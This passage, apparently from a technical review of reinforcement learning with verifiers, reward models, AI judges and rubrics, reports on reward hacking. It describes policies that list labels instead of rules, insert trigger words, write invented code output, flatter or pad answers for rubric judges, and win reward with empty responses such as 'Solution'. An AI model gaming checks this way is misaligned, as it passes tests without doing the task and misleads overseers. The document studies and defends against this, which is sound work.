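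Some programming languages, such as Dafny, come with a similar checker, which tries to prove that a program meets a specification written alongside it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy on a staged reward from the Dafny verifier. The reward rose quickly in training but was lower on problems held back for validation. Because a rising reward may show only that the policy is getting better at passing the checks, the study inspected the programs for ways of exploiting the stages. For example, a very weak specification is easy to satisfy, even with a program that doesn't work.

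### Measuring a checker's errors

A checker can make two kinds of error. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) and b the chance that it rejects a right one (a false negative). A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected gap between them is:

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A verifier with 5% false positives and 20% false negatives accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The gap between these rates is 0.75, so its rewards carry three quarters of the signal that a perfect verifier's would. If the gap is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

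Gupta and Joshi found that the kind of error depends mostly on what a checker tests and who built it. Programs that compare answers with a key rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones written in an unexpected form. They typically accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Acceptance also varies with a checker's settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations of common mathematics checkers given the same set of correct answers written in different ways.

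Software tests err in the other direction, because a program can pass a short list of tests and still be wrong. The original MBPP tests, the kind Li and colleagues used as their oracle, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the fuller tests had also rejected some correct programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Tests written by language models often have the opposite fault. In one study, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct repair.

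Language models used as checkers are more flexible about format than rule-based checkers but accept more wrong answers. On 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had rates of 16.2% and 33.6%. The formula gives a gap of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. This test favors the rule-based checker because most of the answers are easy to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that the choice of checker made little difference on competition problems with numerical answers, but that a strong model-based verifier became very important when answers were hard to check by rule.

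### Random errors and learnable errors

The gap formula assumes that errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzed how such errors affect training and tested the analysis on programming tasks. With a positive gap, the policy improves, but more slowly than it would without errors. With a gap of zero it drifts, and with a negative gap it gets worse no matter how long it trains. False positives also did more harm than false negatives. With the gap fixed at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% when there were no errors.

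Part of the reason may be that verifiers with the same gap between their true and false positive rates can reward very different shares of wrong responses. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, a verifier with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate gives 36% of its rewards to wrong responses. If the two rates are swapped, the gap is still 0.75, but 65% of the rewarded responses are wrong. False positives do the most harm on hard problems, where the policy gives more wrong answers.

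Some policies learn well even when many rewards are wrong at random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% of rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so the gap alone does not guarantee that training will work.

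Verifier errors that follow a pattern can be much worse than random ones, because a policy can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of decimal numbers, whose answers they could check exactly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and made one change to the verifier at a time. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed learning.

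Patterned false negatives usually had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then improved in both cases.

False positives that followed a pattern did lasting harm. One verifier gave full reward to any response that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy stopped improving at about 64% because almost every response earned full reward, leaving little to learn from. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output instead of working through the sum.

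The words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a trigger phrase were more or less accurate than average before training, and how often the phrase appeared. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually became even rarer, because the rewards for correct answers did not reinforce them.

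A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well the trained policy will perform. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer verifier errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the trained policy did worse, probably because the one-sided rule steadily pushed its estimates in one direction. Using a correct verifier for one training step in ten was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step, and even then the policy kept the habit that the faulty verifier had rewarded.

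Wrong answer keys can cause a third kind of harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. With all the keys replaced, the model earned 149% more reward in training than with correct keys, because the keys now matched its mistakes. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ended 9.8 points lower than with correct keys, according to Gupta and Joshi, and replacing even 10% of the keys lowered it by 1.5 points. They report that correcting the training calculation for a known error rate did not help here, and that only rechecking the keys did.

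### Passing the test without doing the task

Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles that give labeled examples and ask for a general rule that explains them. The checker tested only whether an answer produced the right labels for those examples, so models trained with RLVR learned to list each example's label instead of stating a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In training, the checker's reward and the true success rate diverged from about step 250. They stayed close under a stricter checker, which also required an answer to hold for an equivalent version of the puzzle.

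Incomplete tests do not always lead to this. In another reviewed study, incomplete MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong had not grown after 800 steps. A checking error does the most damage when the policy can find a response that triggers it and reuse that response on new problems.

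### Testing a verifier before training

UI-Mate uses a task's verifier as a reward only after checking that it returns 0 for the machine's starting state and 1 for a known successful end state. Suppose the task is to export a report as a PDF, and the verifier only looks for a PDF in a certain folder. If the folder already holds one, the verifier returns 1 for the starting state and fails the check.

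The developers point out that passing both halves of the check is only a minimum, because the known solution and the verifier may be based on the same misunderstanding. They add two harder tests. In one, the verifier must reject a successful result that has been changed into a plausible but wrong one, such as a PDF of last month's report. In the other, it must accept a result reached in a different but legitimate way. The system that writes the verifier is given only the task description and the resulting state, so it cannot copy the steps of the known solution. When real attempts later expose a fault, the developers repair the task and run all the tests again.

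*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing checkers, or feeding them many generated inputs to find wrong answers that they accept. In its controlled experiments, realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls caused search and simple reinforcement learning to produce responses with high rewards but low accuracy. An easy way to find such bugs is to run a strict and a lenient version of the same checker and read the cases where they disagree.

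To catch errors that appear only during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend testing the verifier again on the policy's responses when training ends, and tracking a more trustworthy measure of success alongside the reward.

### When random rewards also work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) raised a different doubt about RLVR. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

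A coin toss accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all right ones, so the gap is zero and the formula predicts no learning. The updates are still not zero, because in most groups the toss accepts some responses and rejects others, and GRPO makes the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. These changes should cancel out over time, so something other than the toss must give them a direction.

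Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping explains the gains under random rewards. With an upper limit of a 20% relative increase, a token at 5% probability reaches the limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which is correlated with correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping has an effect under random rewards, but mainly on how varied the policy's output is. Gupta and Joshi also calculate that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, and they report improvements in some models outside the Qwen family. These findings have led to a rival explanation based on how strong the model was before training.

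Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore built new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math improved steadily on these with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and reversed rewards made accuracy collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3-8B, but none in that of Llama or OLMo.

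Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that none of its training datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, although the list may be incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Accuracy after training differed sharply between prompts with and without an added instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study suggests that the instruction brings out useful habits the model already has, and that some random updates then strengthen them.

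A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the oracle. In the Qwen2.5-Math experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A fair test repeats the training with random rewards, uses models from more than one family, and measures success on problems newer than the models. Such tests are especially important because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

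Comparisons between two rewards on the same model are more reliable. For example, He and colleagues found that code-based verifiers beat model-written answers in runs that both started from the same Qwen model. Q-Probe's gains are also hard to attribute to chance updates, because the language model never changed and a probe trained on random labels would not be expected to favor correct programs.

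## External reward models, AI judges and rubrics as rewards

A verifier needs something definite to check, but advice about a difficult landlord has no answer key, and no software test can score a wedding speech. Trainers who want to reward such responses automatically have to use a learned reward. They can use a reward model someone else trained on preferences, or prompt a general language model to act as a judge. Both can score any text, but the quality of the score depends on the judgements it is based on.

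### Reusing a reward model

An external reward model replaces the verifier in reinforcement learning. It scores each response, and PPO or GRPO updates the policy as before. Its scores have no natural zero, but this rarely matters. If four responses to one prompt score 12, 9, 9 and 6, GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and it would give the same advantages if the scores were 112, 109, 109 and 106.

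The same reward model can also produce the preference pairs that DPO trains on. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the trainer marks the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Standard DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it treats a pair scored 12 and 6 the same as a pair scored 12 and 11.

An AI judge can rank the responses instead. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. The model's average score over five instruction-following benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 44.0. Training the same model with GRPO and an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, brought the average to 44.5.

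### Where Skywork-Reward-V2's judgements came from

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight open reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their training labels came partly from human judgements that Skywork had collected earlier and pooled.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In over 99% of the collection, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, verified fewer than 500,000 pairs over about nine months, though their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week would give a total closer to 100,000. Each pair cost 10 to 70 cents.

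The annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and looked for new pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong. They repeated this cycle eight times. Reward models and AI judges then decided which of the remaining tens of millions of pairs to keep, without human review, partly by checking the existing labels against a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

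The small human share made a large difference. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the process with human guidance reached 83.0, while a version without it stayed below 75. Annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had written guidelines for each pair and tools for checking facts.

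Better reward models produced better policies. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and averaged its scores on four tests of open-ended requests. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average of 33.2. Reinforcement learning with the company's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model did worse, at 31.6, while the largest new reward model gave 40.9, slightly more than the 40.2 of Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

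Liu and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has a drawback. Their annotators followed preset guidelines for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, so the data may miss minority preferences. In early experiments, the reward model tended to learn superficial features such as text format when the data mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences.

### Feedback from AI judges

Trainers can also use a language model to choose between responses. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The company wrote a list of principles, and a language model chose which of two responses better fitted a given principle. A reward model trained on those choices supplied the reward for harmlessness, while human choices still covered helpfulness. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still decide what counts as better,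 but they do it by writing principles or instructions instead of labelling each pair.

Skywork's labelling process is a more recent version in which human-labelled examples guide the AI judges. Liu and colleagues measured how often different methods reproduced the labels of their human-verified set:

| Who labels the pair | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
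| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because the annotators who made the original labels had also used language models. But it suggests that unguided judges are weakest where there is no fact to look up, which is where a trainer most needs a substitute for human opinion.

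A judge can also score responses directly during training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare the policy's answers to factual questions with the known answers, and gives a reward of 1 only if the judge marks the answer correct. It warns that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers, which would train the policy to ramble.

A trained reward model can match a large AI judge while using much less compute per score. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models from their labelling process into one judge, which averaged 86.0 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 88.6 for their best reward model. The combined judge scored higher on a benchmark of correctness (89.6 against 87.2), while the reward model scored higher on a benchmark of real users' choices (79.8 against 75.7).

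### Rubrics

A judge asked for a mark out of ten has to decide for itself what matters. A rubric makes this explicit by listing criteria for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer to each question as a guide. In one version of their method, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

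reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

With a single criterion, such as "the final answer matches the key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, each with a weight of 1.0. It also has three important criteria with a weight of 0.7 each, one optional criterion with a weight of 0.3, and one "pitfall", a mistake to avoid, with a weight of 0.9. The total is 5.3, so a response that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion still earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81.

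The other version shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10. It did better overall, perhaps because the judge can mark down an answer with a dangerous dose more heavily than a fixed weight would allow.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one set of runs, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the policies on 1,000 other prompts. All the rubric runs below used the overall rating.

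| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. A model-written rubric worked as well as the physicians' rubric, but only when the model was given a good answer to work from. Expert judgement entered the process at an earlier stage, as it did with Skywork's labels.

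The finer details of a rubric seemed to matter less. In another set of runs, full rubrics scored 37.2%, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. The score for full rubrics differed by 1.3 points between the two sets of runs, so small differences are not reliable evidence. Generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each question.

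The HealthBench results probably overstate the method's advantage, because GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and testing, and HealthBench also uses rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a fairer test. The method's relative advantage over a plain rating was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Rubrics are also useful for tasks that do have an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards with rubric rewards has worked better than either alone.

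### Gaming a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. It can get the judge to credit criteria it hasn't met, or it can meet every listed criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by regrading responses with stronger judges, which rejected some of the credit the training judge had given. The stronger judges still scored the trained policy above its base model on the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the base model's responses when they compared the two without a rubric. A policy can raise its score by covering more of the listed points while its answers become less precise, less relevant or too long. Stronger judges reduced this problem but did not remove it, because a judge that applies a rubric correctly still ignores whatever the rubric leaves out.

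Bias in the judge can be harder to spot than a bug in a verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways policies exploit rubric judges. Its testbed adds a known bias to the judge so that researchers can see when the policy begins to exploit it during training.

In ordinary training nobody knows the bias in advance, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge always scores too high, its whole curve is higher, but that cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. When the two curves move apart, the policy is probably learning what the training judge scores highly. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the comparison would not reveal errors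 that both judges share.

### Judges that accept empty answers

An AI judge can reward a response that contains no answer, even when the judge has a reference answer to compare it with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was judging whether the policy's answers matched the reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

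The team then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time and Llama3-70B-Instruct accepted them 80.6% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 14.6% but accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6% of school mathematics problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of MATH problems.

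Ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault, because a base policy rarely answers with a single colon and so the tests seldom include such a response. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues tried several repairs:

- **Retraining the judge.** They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the empty responses only 0.1% of the time, although none of them had appeared in its training data. Its agreement with people was still 0.90.
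- **Hiding the question.** When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct saw only the response and the reference answer, its error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there a judge often needs the question to assess the answer.
- **Reasoning and voting.** Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

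Larger judges were not reliably better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions had good agreement and fairly low error rates, but error rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Despite these faults, an AI judge can be more accurate than a rule-based checker. On VerifyBench, which includes answers in words as well as numbers, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, while a standard rule-based mathematics checker was right 67% of the time.

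### Rewards from reference answers

Another way to avoid an easily exploited judge is to use the language model only before training. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn reference answers into simple checks that a program could run. For each prompt, it listed the key points a good answer should cover and picked out short keywords for each point. It also wrote small programs to check stylistic features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

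The content score measures how closely the keywords in a response, and their order, match those in a reference answer. For each key point, it takes the longest series of keywords that both texts share in the same order, then divides its length by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. Suppose the reference contains "risk", "refuse" and "helpline". A response with "risk" and "helpline" scores 2/3. If it repeats "risk" three times before "helpline", it has four matches and scores 2/4, so stuffing a response with keywords can lower its score. The final score averages over the key points and uses the best match among three reference answers.

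Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts with each of several rewards. The figures are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 12.6 |
| BLEU against the reference | 31.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging with a rubric | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 37.3 |
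| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 38.5 |
| Keyword and style checks | 39.8 |

The checks beat the reward model by 2.5 points, and about four fifths of that lead came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday requests, the lead was only 0.8 points. The checks therefore seem best at teaching a policy to follow explicit constraints, and roughly equal to a good reward model otherwise. They also add very little computation, because no reward model or judge runs during training.

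The method shares a weakness with ROUGE-L, since neither score depends on whether the words between the matches make sense or are true. It also ties the policy to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the reference answers, because the reward measures how closely the policy's answers resemble them.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Policies are usually trained on mathematics problems when the reward comes from a verifier and on chat prompts when it comes from a reward model, so differences between them could come from either the prompts or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

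Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings, on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes, without a KL penalty. The prompts were competition problems from MATH, questions with known answers from many subjects (called Web), and open-ended chat requests. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and General-Verifier, a small language model, checked the Web answers. The alternative reward was the score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which was not given reference answers.

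The table gives results in per cent. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and MBPP tests programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with an older GPT-4 model's answers.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
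| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 79.2 on MATH500, about the same as the 79.8 scored by a policy trained on maths prompts with a verifier. The difference is three problems out of 500, smaller than the two-point gap between two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seed. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained policy scored 61.2 and the maths-trained policy scored 29.9.

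The effect of replacing the verifier with the reward model depended on the prompts. On the maths prompts, it changed MATH500 by one point and raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 4.4 points. On the Web prompts, it raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12.7 points. With the reward model fixed, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose steadily as the prompts became more open-ended. A reward model can improve conversational quality only if the prompts elicit responses that can show it, and a competition problem that asks for a boxed number leaves little room for that. The two rewards could not be compared on the chat prompts because no verifier can score them.

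Zhao and colleagues fooled several judges, including General-Verifier, which accepted a blank space as the answer to two thirds of the MATH problems. Yin and colleagues gave General-Verifier only the final answer extracted from each response and deducted half a point if there was none, so an empty response could not earn a reward this way.

### Does the conversational gain hold up?

Longer answers often win comparisons, and the chat-trained policy's median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens, compared with 434 to 440 for the policies trained with verifiers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores already include a statistical correction for length. Without it, the chat policy's win rate was 68.8%, so length explains part of its success but not most of it. On Arena-Hard, correcting for both length and formatting lowered the chat policy's score from 79.4 to 77.0 and the maths policy's from 64.2 to 62.8, which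 narrowed the gap between them only from 15.2 to 14.2 points.

Reliance on AI judges is a more serious weakness. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and no people rated the responses. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell from 61.2 to 21.9 for the chat policy and from 29.9 to 8.9 for the maths policy. The chat policy's lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The judges may also favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, since models closely related to both judges helped label Skywork's preference data. The judges' agreement is good evidence that language models rate the chat policy's answers highly, but it doesn't show how much more people would like them.

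The policies trained with verifiers improved at conversation, from 4.3 to around 30 on AlpacaEval 2, but the maths policy made almost all of its gain in the first five passes. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer, since the base model hit the length limit on a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts and the maths policy on only 3%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, gained much less from a verifier. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 with maths prompts and a verifier, and to 35.1 with chat prompts and the reward model. There is little sign that a verifier makes a model's answers more helpful, beyond teaching a base model to complete them.

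### Can a reward model replace a verifier in mathematics?

The mathematics results don't depend on AI judges' preferences, because the benchmarks have answer keys. The clearest evidence comes from two runs on identical maths problems. Training with the reward model raised the MATH500 score by 7.2 points without using reference answers, compared with 8.2 points for the verifier. One likely reason is that Skywork-Reward-V2 had already learned a lot about correctness. Mathematics and programming made up about 40% of its preference data, and its annotators checked facts and had code run before choosing a response.

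Yin and colleagues also found that a verifier helped on the hardest problems, with 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for the chat policy. But with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat policy led by 15.7% to 13.5%. On programming, the 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the reward model consistently scored a few points lower than those trained with a verifier.

It is less clear how much mathematics either reward taught. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the policy improved about as much as one trained only on such prompts. After one pass through the prompts, the runs had made between half and three quarters of their final gain on MATH500. Training therefore seems to have brought out an existing ability more than it taught a new one. The study did not test this explanation with random rewards, but Jiang and colleagues used them to train a related model, Qwen2.5-3B.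 Random rewards raised its MATH score from 54.0 to 59.7, about the same as the 59.6 it reached with Skywork-Reward-V2. On the five instruction-following benchmarks, random rewards raised its score only from 9.6 to 11.0, while Skywork-Reward-V2 raised it to 28.8. For a Qwen model, then, a gain in following open-ended instructions is much better evidence about the reward than a gain in mathematics.

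Yin and colleagues' results still support using a reward model in place of a verifier for much ordinary mathematics, at least in short training runs like theirs, which each lasted 60 rounds of updates. The results may not extend to much longer training, where DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because policies exploited them.

### Using both rewards

A developer can train on maths and chat prompts together and use a different reward for each. With an equal mix of the two, scoring maths with the verifier and chat with the reward model gave 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Scoring everything with the reward model gave 78.6 and 54.0. When combining the two rewards, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1. Otherwise the chat prompts could have dominated the updates.

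They also tried the rewards one after the other, which doubled the amount of training. Maths with a verifier followed by chat with the reward model gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone. In the opposite order, the later maths training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

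Conversational performance kept improving with more chat prompts. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2, and MATH500 scores were 76.4, 78.6 and 79.2. The larger sets also meant more updates, so it is unclear whether the extra prompts or the extra training produced the gains.

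## Gold reward models and the measurement of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, in which a policy gets worse while its score keeps rising, usually sets in if training against a reward model lasts long enough. To choose a stopping point in advance, a developer needs to know how true quality changes during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used an oracle because human raters were too expensive. Estimating how often people prefer one policy to another takes many labels, especially when the two are close, and fitting a curve means repeating the estimate at many points in many runs.

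### Replacing the raters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, defining its scores as the truth. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, just as RLHF would train them on human choices. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the policy's gold score, which had no influence on the optimisation.

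"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimises against a proxy reward model in two ways. Best-of-n draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy model scores highest. Reinforcement learning with PPO changes the policy, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With either method, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates this, although single prompts are more erratic than the average. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

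### The two laws

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, measured in standard deviations of that score. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

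The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Beyond those distances, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

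For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9, so d is about 2.4. The table below continues the calculation with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

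The gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take roughly 200 billion samples, so with these values best-of-n wastes computing time long before it ruins the output. Reinforcement learning lacks this practical limit, since without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

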